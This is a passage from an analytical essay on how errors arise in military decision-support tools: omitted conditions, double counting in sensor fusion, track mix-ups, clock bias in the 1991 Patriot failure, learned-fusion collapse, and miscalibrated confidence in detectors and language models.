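An omitted condition is more harmful than random error because it breaks that assumption. Leaving out cloud inflates the score of every option that relies on the camera and of no option that relies on the radar. Suppose that each option a tool generates has a one-in-ten chance of using the camera, and the rest use the radar. The tool ranks a camera option first whenever its list contains one. With the chance of cloud at 60%:

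| Options generated | Chance that a camera option comes first | True chance of finding the boat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.52 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.43 |

Each added option raises the stated chance of finding the boat but lowers the true chance, because the search in effect selects the option whose stated chance is most inflated by the missing factor.

Two things limit the damage. First, an error that affects every option equally does not change the ranking. If low cloud hampered both aircraft equally, the tool would overestimate its chances but still choose correctly. Smith and Winkler found that the optimizer's curse weakens when errors are shared. Second, a longer list contains more radar options, so an officer who knows about the cloud can skip the top entry and choose one of them.

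How the tool presents its options therefore matters. The planning system that Park and colleagues propose would generate many COAs, estimate each one's chance of success by simulation and pick the one with the highest estimate, which is the procedure the curse applies to. Col. Ohlund, by contrast, told DefenseScoop after the 2026 MASH trial that he wanted computers "to ruminate over every possible multi-domain effect" and give the commander a menu. A menu is safer than a single recommendation, unless the software fills it by ranking hundreds of options on the same flawed score and showing only the top few.

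Smith and Winkler propose pulling each score towards a prior estimate, such as the average result of past searches. This corrects the exaggerated expectation, but if the tool pulls every score towards the same average by the same proportion, the camera still ranks first. The camera loses its lead only if someone has entered in the tool that the camera's score is less reliable than the radar's. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from, and explores choosing the option that can absorb the largest error and still meet a minimum requirement. This has the same problem if the tool has no information about the clouds. If the headquarters requires a detection probability of 0.5, the camera's score has a margin of 0.4 and the radar's only 0.2, so the camera looks more robust unless someone assigns it more than twice the radar's uncertainty.

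### Four remedies

The most direct remedy is a hard constraint that forbids the camera whenever the chance of cloud exceeds 25%. Like the constraint for the foggy airfield, it doesn't cover conditions that nobody encoded, and engineers have to write a separate rule for each combination of sensor and condition. The 25% threshold also depends on having a radar that finds the boat 70% of the time. If the radar is under repair, the rule leaves the headquarters with no plan, although the camera would still find the boat 42% of the time. Putting the formula $0.9 - 0.8p$ into the score avoids this problem, but someone then has to measure how well the camera performs under cloud.

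A tool can also attach validity conditions to each option, for example "0.9 only if the air between the aircraft and the water is clear". The condition stays with the plan, so a pilot who sees cloud over the bay can apply it at the last moment, even if the headquarters has no weather data. But ten options with five conditions each give an officer 50 things to check, and an officer in a hurry will skip many of them unless software checks some. The method also covers only conditions that the tool's designers knew about.

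Live weather data addresses a different weakness, since a correct rule is useless with an old forecast. In the example, a perfect report would let the headquarters send the camera on the 40% of days that are clear and the radar on the rest, for a total of $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.78$. A tool given only the 60% chance of cloud always sends the radar and gets 0.70. The perfect report therefore adds 0.08, much less than the 0.28 gained by taking cloud into account at all.

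An imperfect weather report is worth even less. Its value falls to about 0.04 if it is right 90% of the time, whether the day is clear or cloudy, and to nothing if it is right 80% of the time. When the 80% report indicates clear air, there is still a 27% chance of cloud, so the radar remains the better choice and the report never changes the decision. A headquarters might pay for an expensive weather feed that doesn't improve its searches.

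The data must also describe the conditions that affect the sensor in the place where it will be used. Cloud above the aircraft doesn't affect a camera that points down, and a reading from an airfield may not apply to a bay 50 kilometres away. *Maritime situational awareness* points to instruments on the ship that measure airborne particles and light, which indicate visibility directly. Where no live data exist, past records can at least supply a value for $p$. Riely used a database from 795 weather stations that covers 74 climatic regions by season and time of day.

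Even a good feed has no effect unless the planning model uses it. Park and colleagues' design includes weather data, but the examples they list are precipitation, temperature and wind speed, and a system that used only those would still miss the cloud. After DASH-3, Ohlund told Henley that his team was committed to integrating weather data into future models. Henley's account of a later DASH event describes realistic geography, logistics and changes to the rules of engagement, but doesn't mention weather.

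The easiest remedy is to have the tool list the factors it did not consider. An optimiser can do this reliably, because a program can compare the optimiser's variables with a standard checklist. Armies already use the planning factors that Park and colleagues cite: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops, time and civil considerations. "Weather: not considered" beside the 0.9 would give the officer a reason to call a forecaster. But the officer can't tell from that line whether the weather matters today, and people will soon stop reading it if it appears on every plan. The tool also can't list a factor that is missing from the checklist.

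A language model's list of the factors it considered is less trustworthy because the list is itself generated text. The model may include weather because a forecast was in its input, even if the forecast had no influence on the plan. Changing the forecast and running the tool again is a better check, since a plan that never changes probably doesn't depend on the weather.

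## Errors created by combining data

Combining data from different sensors, such as an infrared camera and a radar, usually improves an estimate, because independent sensors rarely make the same mistake at the same time. But the standard calculation lowers the stated error with every report it adds, even if the report contains nothing new. When the calculation's assumptions fail, the combined estimate can be less accurate than the best single sensor's and still have a smaller stated error.

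### The rule for independent reports

Suppose two sensors place an aircraft at $x_1$ and $x_2$ along a line. Their errors average zero and have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. (With a standard deviation of 10 metres, about two-thirds of reports fall within 10 metres of the truth.) If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each report in inverse proportion to its variance, the square of its standard deviation:

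$$\hat x = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} + \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}.$$

If the coastal radar has a standard deviation of 10 metres and the ship's radar 20, the coastal radar gets 80% of the weight and the fused estimate has a standard deviation of 8.9 metres. If both radars have a standard deviation of 10 metres, the fused estimate's is 7.1 metres. The Kalman filter uses the same weighting to combine its own prediction with a new measurement.

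The formula for $\hat\sigma$ uses the sensors' stated errors but not the positions they reported. Two reports with stated errors of 10 metres therefore combine into an estimate with a stated error of 7.1 metres, whether the reported positions are five metres apart or five kilometres apart. Tracking software guards against this by refusing to combine reports that differ too much. Two independent reports of the same object, each with a 10-metre error, should typically differ by about 14 metres, so a designer might reject any pair more than three times that far apart.

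### Double counting

Now suppose the ship never saw the aircraft and only relayed the coastal radar's measurement under its own name. The two reports are identical, so they pass the check. The fused position matches the original, and its true standard deviation is still 10 metres, but the system calculates 7.1. A range of plus or minus 14 metres, which should contain the aircraft 95% of the time, contains it only 83% of the time. If ten copies arrive, the calculated figure falls to 3.2 metres and the 95% range contains the aircraft less than half the time.

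Exact copies of a report are fairly easy to detect. Shared data is harder to detect when each station has combined it with data of its own. *Treatment of Dependent Information in Multisensor Kalman Filtering and Data Fusion*, by Noack, Sijs and colleagues, gives an example. Station A sends its measurement to stations B and C. Each combines it with its own measurement and forwards only the result to station D, which can't detect that both results include A's data.

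If all three sensors have a standard deviation of 10 metres, B and C each send D an estimate with a standard deviation of 7.1. Treating the two as independent, D states 5.0 metres. But A's measurement now makes up half of D's estimate and the other two a quarter each, so the true figure is

$$10\sqrt{\left(\tfrac12\right)^2+\left(\tfrac14\right)^2+\left(\tfrac14\right)^2} \approx 6.1 \text{ metres}.$$

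Even a perfect combination of the three raw measurements would have a standard deviation of 5.8 metres, so D's stated precision is higher than its sensor network can provide.

Engineers also call this problem "rumor propagation" (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, 2023) or "data incest" (Forsling, Sjanic and colleagues, *Decentralized Data Fusion*, a Linköping University poster). In a network with loops, a station's own report can come back to it through other stations and seem to confirm its existing estimate.

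Double counting does even more harm to judgements of identity, because repeated evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose one in five aircraft that behave like an unidentified aircraft are hostile, so the prior odds that it is hostile are 1 to 4. A radar operator then reports that it has turned towards the ships, which is four times as likely if the aircraft is hostile than if it is not. The odds become 1 to 1, a 50% chance. But the same observation may also reach headquarters in an intelligence summary and in an allied message based on that summary. Software that counts it three times multiplies the prior odds by 64 and arrives at 16 to 1, or 94%. A language model that calculates no odds may still lead an officer to the same conclusion by writing "three sources report a turn towards the ships".

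Noack and colleagues note that a network can avoid double counting by labelling every measurement with its origin and sending the raw data to one centre. This takes a lot of communication capacity, and *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) points out that the centre becomes a single point of failure. Both are drawbacks for a military network that may lose ships or radio links. A ship that receives only a track over Link 16 usually can't separate out the shared data on its own.

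Labels also miss a second cause of dependence. Two stations may track an aircraft with separate radars and exchange no data, yet both predict that it will fly straight. When it turns, both predictions are wrong in the same direction. Suppose each estimate has an independent error of 8 metres and a shared error of 6 metres, for a total of 10. The standard rule again gives an error of 7.1 metres for the combined estimate, but the true error is 8.2 metres, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part.

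### Covariance intersection

When nobody knows how much two estimates have in common, the usual remedy is covariance intersection, a method from the 1990s. It replaces the variance with a covariance matrix $P$, which describes the error in every direction, and combines two estimates as follows:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_2^{-1}, \qquad P^{-1}\hat x = \omega P_1^{-1}\hat x_1 + (1-\omega)P_2^{-1}\hat x_2,$$

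where $\omega$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software usually chooses to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. Without $\omega$ and $1-\omega$, this is the rule for independent reports.

The two weights add up to one, so the method averages the information in the two estimates, whereas the ordinary rule adds it. Noack and colleagues describe this equivalently as dividing the first covariance by $\omega$ and the second by $1-\omega$, which makes both larger, and then fusing the estimates as if they were independent. With $\omega$ at one half, the method treats two 10-metre reports as 14-metre reports, and fusing them gives 10 metres again. This is correct if one report is a copy of the other. It is also safe in every other case, because the average of two errors with standard deviations of 10 metres can't have a standard deviation above 10 metres, however closely the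 errors are related.

Forsling, Noack and Hendeby describe the general guarantee that the stated covariance is never smaller than the true one, whatever the hidden correlation between the inputs, provided that neither input understates its own error. The method can't correct a radar whose stated error is 10 metres but whose true error is 50 metres.

Covariance intersection guards against the worst case, which makes it too cautious in ordinary ones. If two radars really are independent, it still gives an uncertainty of 10 metres where 7.1 would be correct. If one sensor is better than the other in every direction, minimising the uncertainty sets $\omega$ to 0 or 1, so the software discards the worse sensor's data. The method does best when sensors have different weaknesses. If one radar is accurate to 10 metres east–west and 100 metres north–south, and another the reverse, covariance intersection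 gives about 14 metres in both directions. This is far better overall than either radar alone, but fusion that treats the radars as independent would give 10 metres. The variance from covariance intersection is twice as large, as Forsling and colleagues find for this kind of geometry.

This caution is unavoidable when the correlation between two estimates is completely unknown. In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove that covariance intersection gives the best possible bound in that case, though not necessarily for three or more estimates. Improving on that bound requires some knowledge of what the two estimates share. Split covariance intersection, a variant, inflates only the part of each estimate's covariance that might come from shared errors. In the example with four stations, B and C could each tell D how much of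 their variance came from A. The table compares the results.

| Rule at station D | Stated standard deviation | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Treat B and C as independent | 5.0 m | 6.1 m |
| Covariance intersection | 7.1 m | 6.1 m |
| Split covariance intersection | 6.1 m | 6.1 m |

With equal weights, all three rules put the aircraft in the same place, so an officer would see a difference only if the map also displayed the stated error.

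Funk and colleagues measured the gain from such knowledge in a simulation with 16 stations and 20 moving objects. Ordinary covariance intersection applies one weight to everything that two stations exchange, so a well-connected station gave almost no weight to data from a less central one, even on objects for which the less central station had received data sooner. Using separate weights for objects known to be independent of each other cut the position error by 33% and the stated uncertainty by 40%, and the results still passed a test for overconfidence. In *Overlapping Covariance Intersection*, Pedroso, Batista and Heemels (2026) extend the idea to networks in which several stations each have part of the information about how the errors are related. They warn that ignoring the correlations gives "deceivingly tighter" error bounds and makes the estimate itself worse.

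Overstating the error around a track also causes problems, because more nearby objects could then plausibly belong to it, which makes it harder to decide which report goes with which track.

### Wrong association

The calculations so far apply only if the reports concern the same object. Suppose that a friendly fighter and the unknown aircraft fly side by side, 300 metres apart, and that each new radar report has a sideways error of 100 metres. Tracking software that pairs reports with tracks by the smallest total distance will swap the two aircraft whenever the errors reverse their order. Even with perfect predictions, this happens in 1.7% of updates, so the chance of at least one swap in 30 updates is about 40%. At a separation of 100 metres, the software swaps the aircraft in 24% of updates.

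After the software swaps the tracks of a friendly fighter and an unknown aircraft, the fighter's valid IFF reply may be attached to the unknown aircraft's track, while the fighter is labeled "unknown". Both tracks can look smooth and have small error estimates. Multiple-hypothesis tracking helps if the aircraft separate soon, but it helps less if they stay close together, because the number of possible pairings grows and the software has to discard some of them.

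Software can also merge two objects into one. Suppose that two boats are moored 30 metres apart and two sensors, each with a standard deviation of 10 metres, detect one boat each. The 30-metre gap is only about twice the typical difference between two such reports of the same object, so the pair passes the check for a match. The map then shows a single boat in open water between the real ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1 metres in its position.

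Daum (2006) reports in *A system approach to real world multi-sensor data fusion* that letting each sensor build its own tracks and then combining them frequently works better in practice than pooling all raw measurements in one tracker, even though pooling is optimal in theory. Daum gives two main reasons, limited sensor resolution and leftover sensor bias. A sensor with poor resolution may record two neighbouring aircraft as a single detection, which no pairing rule can then assign correctly. Sending raw data to one centre may therefore solve double counting and still produce a worse picture.

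### Misaligned sensors and late reports

A bias is an error that stays the same from one report to the next. If a radar's crew sets north one degree off, every aircraft at a range of 50 kilometres appears about 870 metres to one side of its true position. Averaging reduces random errors but not bias. For an average of 16 reports, each with a random error of 100 metres, the usual formula gives an error of 25 metres, but the track is still about 870 metres off.

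The effect on the fused picture depends on how much disagreement between radars the software accepts. If it pairs the misaligned radar's reports with a correct radar's and weights them equally, the aircraft appears 435 metres from its true position. If it rejects the pairing, the map shows two aircraft where there is one. An officer might take the false aircraft for a second attacker, and would probably find data from two radars more convincing than data from one. Engineers can measure the bias by pointing both radars at an object at a known position, but they have to repeat the measurement whenever a radar moves or its equipment drifts.

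Late reports cause a similar displacement. An aircraft at 400 knots covers about 206 metres a second, so a five-second-old report places it about a kilometre behind its actual position. If the report has a correct time stamp, software can predict the aircraft's current position and increase the stated error to allow for a possible turn. But if the network stamps messages with their time of arrival instead of the time of measurement, the software treats the old position as current, and the stated error doesn't account for the kilometre of displacement.

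The best-documented military failure of this kind predates modern AI and involved a single system's clock. In February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, traced the failure to how the battery's computer calculated time. The computer counted tenths of a second and converted the count to a decimal number with limited precision. The conversion error grew with the count, so it was larger the longer the battery ran.

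After each detection, the software calculated where the missile should appear next and ignored everything outside that area. The time error moved the area away from the missile:

| Hours of continuous operation | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After the system had run for about 20 hours, the missile would be outside the area where the system looked for it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so it discarded radar returns that it needed. Restarting the system would have reset the clock and took about a minute and a half at most.

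Israeli crews had recorded the shift after the system had run for eight hours, and they passed the data to the US Army two weeks before the attack. Army officials wrote a correction but assumed that nobody ran the system long enough for it to fail. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

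Unlike the aircraft that appears a kilometre behind its true position, the Scud didn't appear as a track at all. In both cases, the software made no allowance for clock error, either in its stated uncertainty or in the size of its search area. To notice the error, a person watching the screen would have needed to know how long the Patriot battery had been running and what that implied.

### When a neural network does the fusing

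The fusion methods above use explicit formulas, so an engineer can at least inspect the weight of each sensor. Learned fusion replaces the formulas with a neural network, which turns each sensor's data into numerical features, merges them and outputs the objects it detects. The network's training determines how much each sensor affects the output, and nobody sets a variance for each one.

Most of the public test data comes from self-driving cars, which often combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested three systems that merge data from both sensors into one map seen from above. The systems scored 67 to 69 out of 100 on mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. All three scored 0.0 when the lidar was switched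 off, even though the cameras were working normally.

A detector that used only cameras scored 32.6 on the same task, so the fused systems did far worse than their cameras would have done alone. Losing the cameras did much less damage, leaving scores of 56 to 59.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to "modality dominance". Lidar measures distances directly, while a network has to infer them from camera images. Relying on lidar is therefore the easiest way to reduce errors during training, so training does little to develop a camera path that works alone, especially if the lidar never fails in the training data. When the lidar does fail, the network still merges the lidar's empty or corrupted features with the good camera features, a combination that the later layers were never trained on.

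Training on examples with missing sensors should help, but how much depends on how it is done. The second row of the table shows one of the three systems after the researchers trained it with a sensor randomly removed. The third row shows their redesign, Grace-BEV, which first trains a separate camera path and then learns to combine it with the lidar. CMT, a different type of network, was also trained with missing sensors.

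| System | Both sensors | Lidar lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT, original | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT, trained with missing sensors | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |

The collapse to zero is thus a weakness of particular designs. But even the best systems lose nearly half their score without lidar, and Grace-BEV recovers only about what a camera-only detector would have found. Removing sensors during training is a simple remedy, but it made the original network perform worse when all the sensors worked, so a developer who tested only on clean data would probably have left it out.

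In a separate experiment, *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same pattern in BEVFusion, which scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.4 with lidar alone and 1.1 with cameras alone. The paper also tested misalignment and delay between the sensors, using a broader score that was 70.3 on clean data. That score fell to 58.4, 49.4 and 42.4 as the spatial misalignment grew, and to 62.8, 53.9 and 46.8 as one sensor lagged further behind the other. Learned fusion is therefore vulnerable to the same errors as the formulas, but it has no alignment setting for an engineer to correct.

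Snow on a lens may not trigger a fault light, as a missing sensor tends to, because the sensor keeps sending data in the expected format. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, tested this condition with simulated weather. One detector's score for finding cars fell from 85.9 in clear conditions to 45.1 in fog, 42.0 in rain and 34.6 in snow. Small correction modules, added without retraining the detector, raised the scores to 60.3, 62.2 and 54.7. Weather doesn't have to lower scores this much, since the paper also lists published results for another system, RoboFusion, whose best version scored above 85 in fog, rain and snow.

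The dominant sensor varies with the combination. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that five systems combining cameras with radar depended heavily on the camera, because automotive radar returns only a few scattered points. The paper studies deliberate interference, which can cause the same failures as weather or a broken sensor, and concludes that fusion "does not inherently guarantee robustness". A second sensor adds protection only if the system can still work when the first gives false readings.

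These tests all use driving data, so the scores don't measure the error rate of any military system. A car's sensors sit a metre or two apart, share a clock and detect pedestrians and vehicles within roughly a hundred metres. A fleet's sensors are on different ships and aircraft, have a much longer range and use radar more than lidar. Much military tracking also relies on the explicit statistical methods, which don't learn to favour one sensor, although misstating a sensor's variance can have a similar effect. Most of the failures in these tests are also simulated, and real snow may differ from the simulation.

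The cause probably does carry over. Any network can come to depend on one sensor if that sensor was reliable throughout training, and armed forces will find it hard to collect examples of every failure that combat might bring. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026), a broader benchmark, supports this view. It tested six types of model on nine datasets from fields that included air quality, heart rate, batteries and a chemical plant. Each model estimated one quantity from several sensors, and the researchers corrupted one sensor at a time. Every model had at least one failure setting in which it did worse than always guessing the average from the training data.

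Many of the faults that Brandt and colleagues describe produce readings within a sensor's valid range, so a simple limit check would miss them. The models also ranked differently on different datasets, so an armed force can't assume that the most robust model for cars will be the most robust for ships. It would have to run equivalent tests with its own sensors.

### Errors across a chain of tools

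A fused picture is usually the input to another program. One tool may identify an object, a second rank the possible responses and a third write a plan, as in the US Air Force's MASH trial. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 86\%$$

of the time. If software handled all 13 of Col. Ohlund's planning steps at 95% each, they would all be right only 51% of the time.

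The errors of such tools are unlikely to be independent, because the tools often use the same database, language model or fused track. Shared errors raise the chain's overall accuracy. If a stale record misleads all three tools in the same cases, the chain is right up to 95% of the time, compared with 85% if their errors never coincide.

Shared errors do harm when people use one tool to check another. If three tools are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 99.3% of the time. If they all fail on the same cases, the vote will be right only 95% of the time, and their agreement adds no evidence. Treating it as evidence is the same double counting that happens with sensors. An officer who sees the identification, ranking and planning tools all treat an aircraft as hostile may count three separate findings, although the last two tools took the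 label from the first.

A tool that is 95% accurate in testing may be less accurate in a chain. Developers usually test tools on clean, complete inputs, but in a chain, a later tool receives another program's output, which may be correct but late, oddly formatted or missing a field. If this lowers the second and third tools' accuracy to 85%, the accuracy of the three-tool chain drops to 69%. Checks between the tools can raise accuracy. If a person or program corrects half of each tool's errors before passing the output on, three tools that are each 95% accurate give 93% overall.

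Such checks are harder if each tool passes on only its top answer. Suppose the first tool gives a 55% chance that the aircraft is hostile and a 45% chance that it is a lost airliner. If it sends only the word "hostile", the second tool ranks responses to a hostile aircraft and the third writes a good plan for the best of them, and neither output mentions the airliner. If the first tool also sent the probabilities, the later tools could favour responses that suit both cases, such as a radio call or a closer look, but only if the 55% is reliable.

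## Stated confidence and actual accuracy

In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of experimental software that recognised missiles in sensor data. The software was right about 25% of the time, but its stated confidence was 90%. Defense One originally reported this in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest, *Radar Sweep* (2021), carried on December 13.

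The software first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique (slanting) view, and it did well. Its accuracy fell sharply when it had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account doesn't show which change caused the drop. He also didn't say how many images were involved, and image recognition has improved since 2021, so the case illustrates a kind of failure but can't show how common it is today.

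Suppose a headquarters sends an aircraft for a closer look whenever the software's confidence in a label is above 80%. This threshold makes sense if a useful flight gains one unit of value and a wasted flight loses four. If the software gives 100 labels a confidence of 90%, and 90 of the resulting flights are useful, the headquarters gains 90 units and loses 40. If only 25 are useful, it gains 25 and loses 300. Raising the threshold to 85% wouldn't help, because the stated confidence would still be above it.

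### What calibration means

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the standard definition, given in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), a fraction $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ are correct.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. A detector that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help an officer pick out the wrong answers. Confidence helps with this when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when the ranking is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

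Trust is different again, because it describes the person. An officer can distrust a well-calibrated tool or rely on a badly calibrated one.

### How to measure it

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident tool's points lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

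$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\,\bigr|.$$

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to state a probability for each. After removing unsuitable problems, they compared the remaining 87 forecasts with the results.

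| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's expected calibration error was 0.51, so its forecasts were too high by about 51 percentage points on average. It solved nine problems, though its forecasts implied it would solve about 54. The forecasts were still useful for ranking problems by how likely the model was to solve them, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 24% of the problems it rated at 75% or higher and 7% of the rest.

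The model also chose the problems based on its own estimates, so the optimizer's curse probably explains part of the gap. It made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

ECE depends on where the evaluator draws the bins, and a tool can score a perfect zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability that an answer is right and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts scored 0.35, worse than the 0.25 a tool would get by stating 50% every time.

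A pooled score can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a detector assigns 85% confidence to every label and is right 95% of the time under clear skies and 75% of the time under cloud. If half the test images are cloudy, its ECE is zero, even though it is overconfident on the cloudy ones. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026), which combines optical and radar images, avoids this by reporting calibration separately for cloudy and cloud-free scenes.

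### Why calibration fails in new conditions

A reliability diagram describes a model's performance under test conditions, and it may not apply after a distribution shift. An image classifier typically gives each of its labels a probability, and these add up to 100% even if the object in the picture fits none of the labels. Training adjusts the probabilities using the available pictures. If none of them shows a missile from above, training doesn't correct a high probability for the wrong label on such a picture.

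More sophisticated uncertainty estimates have the same problem. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites work by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that several popular methods, including averaging the predictions of separately trained networks, were much worse calibrated when the data shifted. In *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of an image model often produced "confident errors" on unfamiliar data, although a method designed for the problem did better.

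Calibration can fail even if every object looks exactly as it did in training, because the objects may be rarer in use. Suppose an object is present in 1 case in 100, and a detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning it raises an alarm for 95% of the objects it is meant to detect, and 95% specificity, meaning it raises no alarm in 95% of cases without one.

In 10,000 cases, the object is present in 100, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also raises false alarms in 5% of the other 9,900 cases, which makes 495. Of its 590 alarms, only 95 are right:

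$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%.$$

The result depends heavily on how common the object is.

| Object present in | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 case in 2 | 95% |
| 1 case in 10 | 68% |
| 1 case in 100 | 16% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 2% |

Developers often test detectors on sets in which half the images contain the object, because a set with a realistic share of a rare object would have to be huge. An alarm labelled "95%" in such a test is far too confident on patrol, where the object is much rarer. If the rule is to act only when the probability is above 80%, this alarm would justify action only where the object is present in more than about 17% of cases.

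If the headquarters knows how common the object is, it can correct the figure with the formula above. A second detector of the same quality also helps if its errors are independent of the first's. When both raise an alarm, the chance that the object is there rises from 16% to 78%. If both detectors make the same mistakes, the second adds only false certainty, as in double counting. The lack of an alarm from one detector is very informative, because the object is absent in 99.9% of such cases.

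### What a language model's confidence is worth

A user can ask a language model to state its confidence in words, or software can read the probabilities the model computed for the tokens of its answer. The stated confidence is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often those people are right.

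Some models nevertheless state their confidence quite well. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded their stated confidence by Brier score, where lower is better. With four options, guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time gives a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models scored worse than the guessing baseline. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was newer than several Google models that did better.

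*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a test closer to staff work. Six frontier models each answered 41 questions three times, using a folder that mixed relevant financial documents with irrelevant ones. GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98, but only 81% of them were right. For Claude Fable 5's answers in the same range, confidence averaged 94 and 89% were right.

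Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. The figure was that high partly because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers for their wording, and a provisional rescoring lowered it to about 50%. Even after the rescoring, a rule of acting on any answer with a stated confidence of at least 80% would have let through about half the errors.

A headquarters also cannot assume that low-confidence answers are the ones to check. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a narrow task, judging a writer's age from a text. In five of them, confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. If a headquarters sent a reviewer only the low-confidence answers from such a model, it could catch fewer errors than if it picked the same number of answers at random.

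Token probabilities sometimes predict accuracy better than stated confidence does, but this depends on how the evaluator reads them. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. When they read the probability after the bare question, the average AUROC was 0.57, barely better than chance. When they read it after the prompt that had produced the answer, AUROC rose to 0.76. Stated confidence scored 0.70, better than the first reading but worse than the second. Kim and Kang mainly used small open models, though the effect also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

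*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally calibrated in English, but that in African languages their ECEs were 0.56 and 0.43, respectively. A model's record on English reports is therefore weak evidence about its confidence on a local-language message. Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out.

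### Training that rewards guessing

One cause of overconfidence is the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this pushes developers towards models that guess.

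Kalai and colleagues also tested whether models stop guessing when the instructions state a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points and a right one earns one point, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. (With $L=4$, this gives the 80% threshold for the reconnaissance flights.) They gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 4,326 factual questions with scoring rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

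Developers can change the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a small model to give an answer and a confidence $q$, with the reward

$$R = y - (q-y)^2,$$

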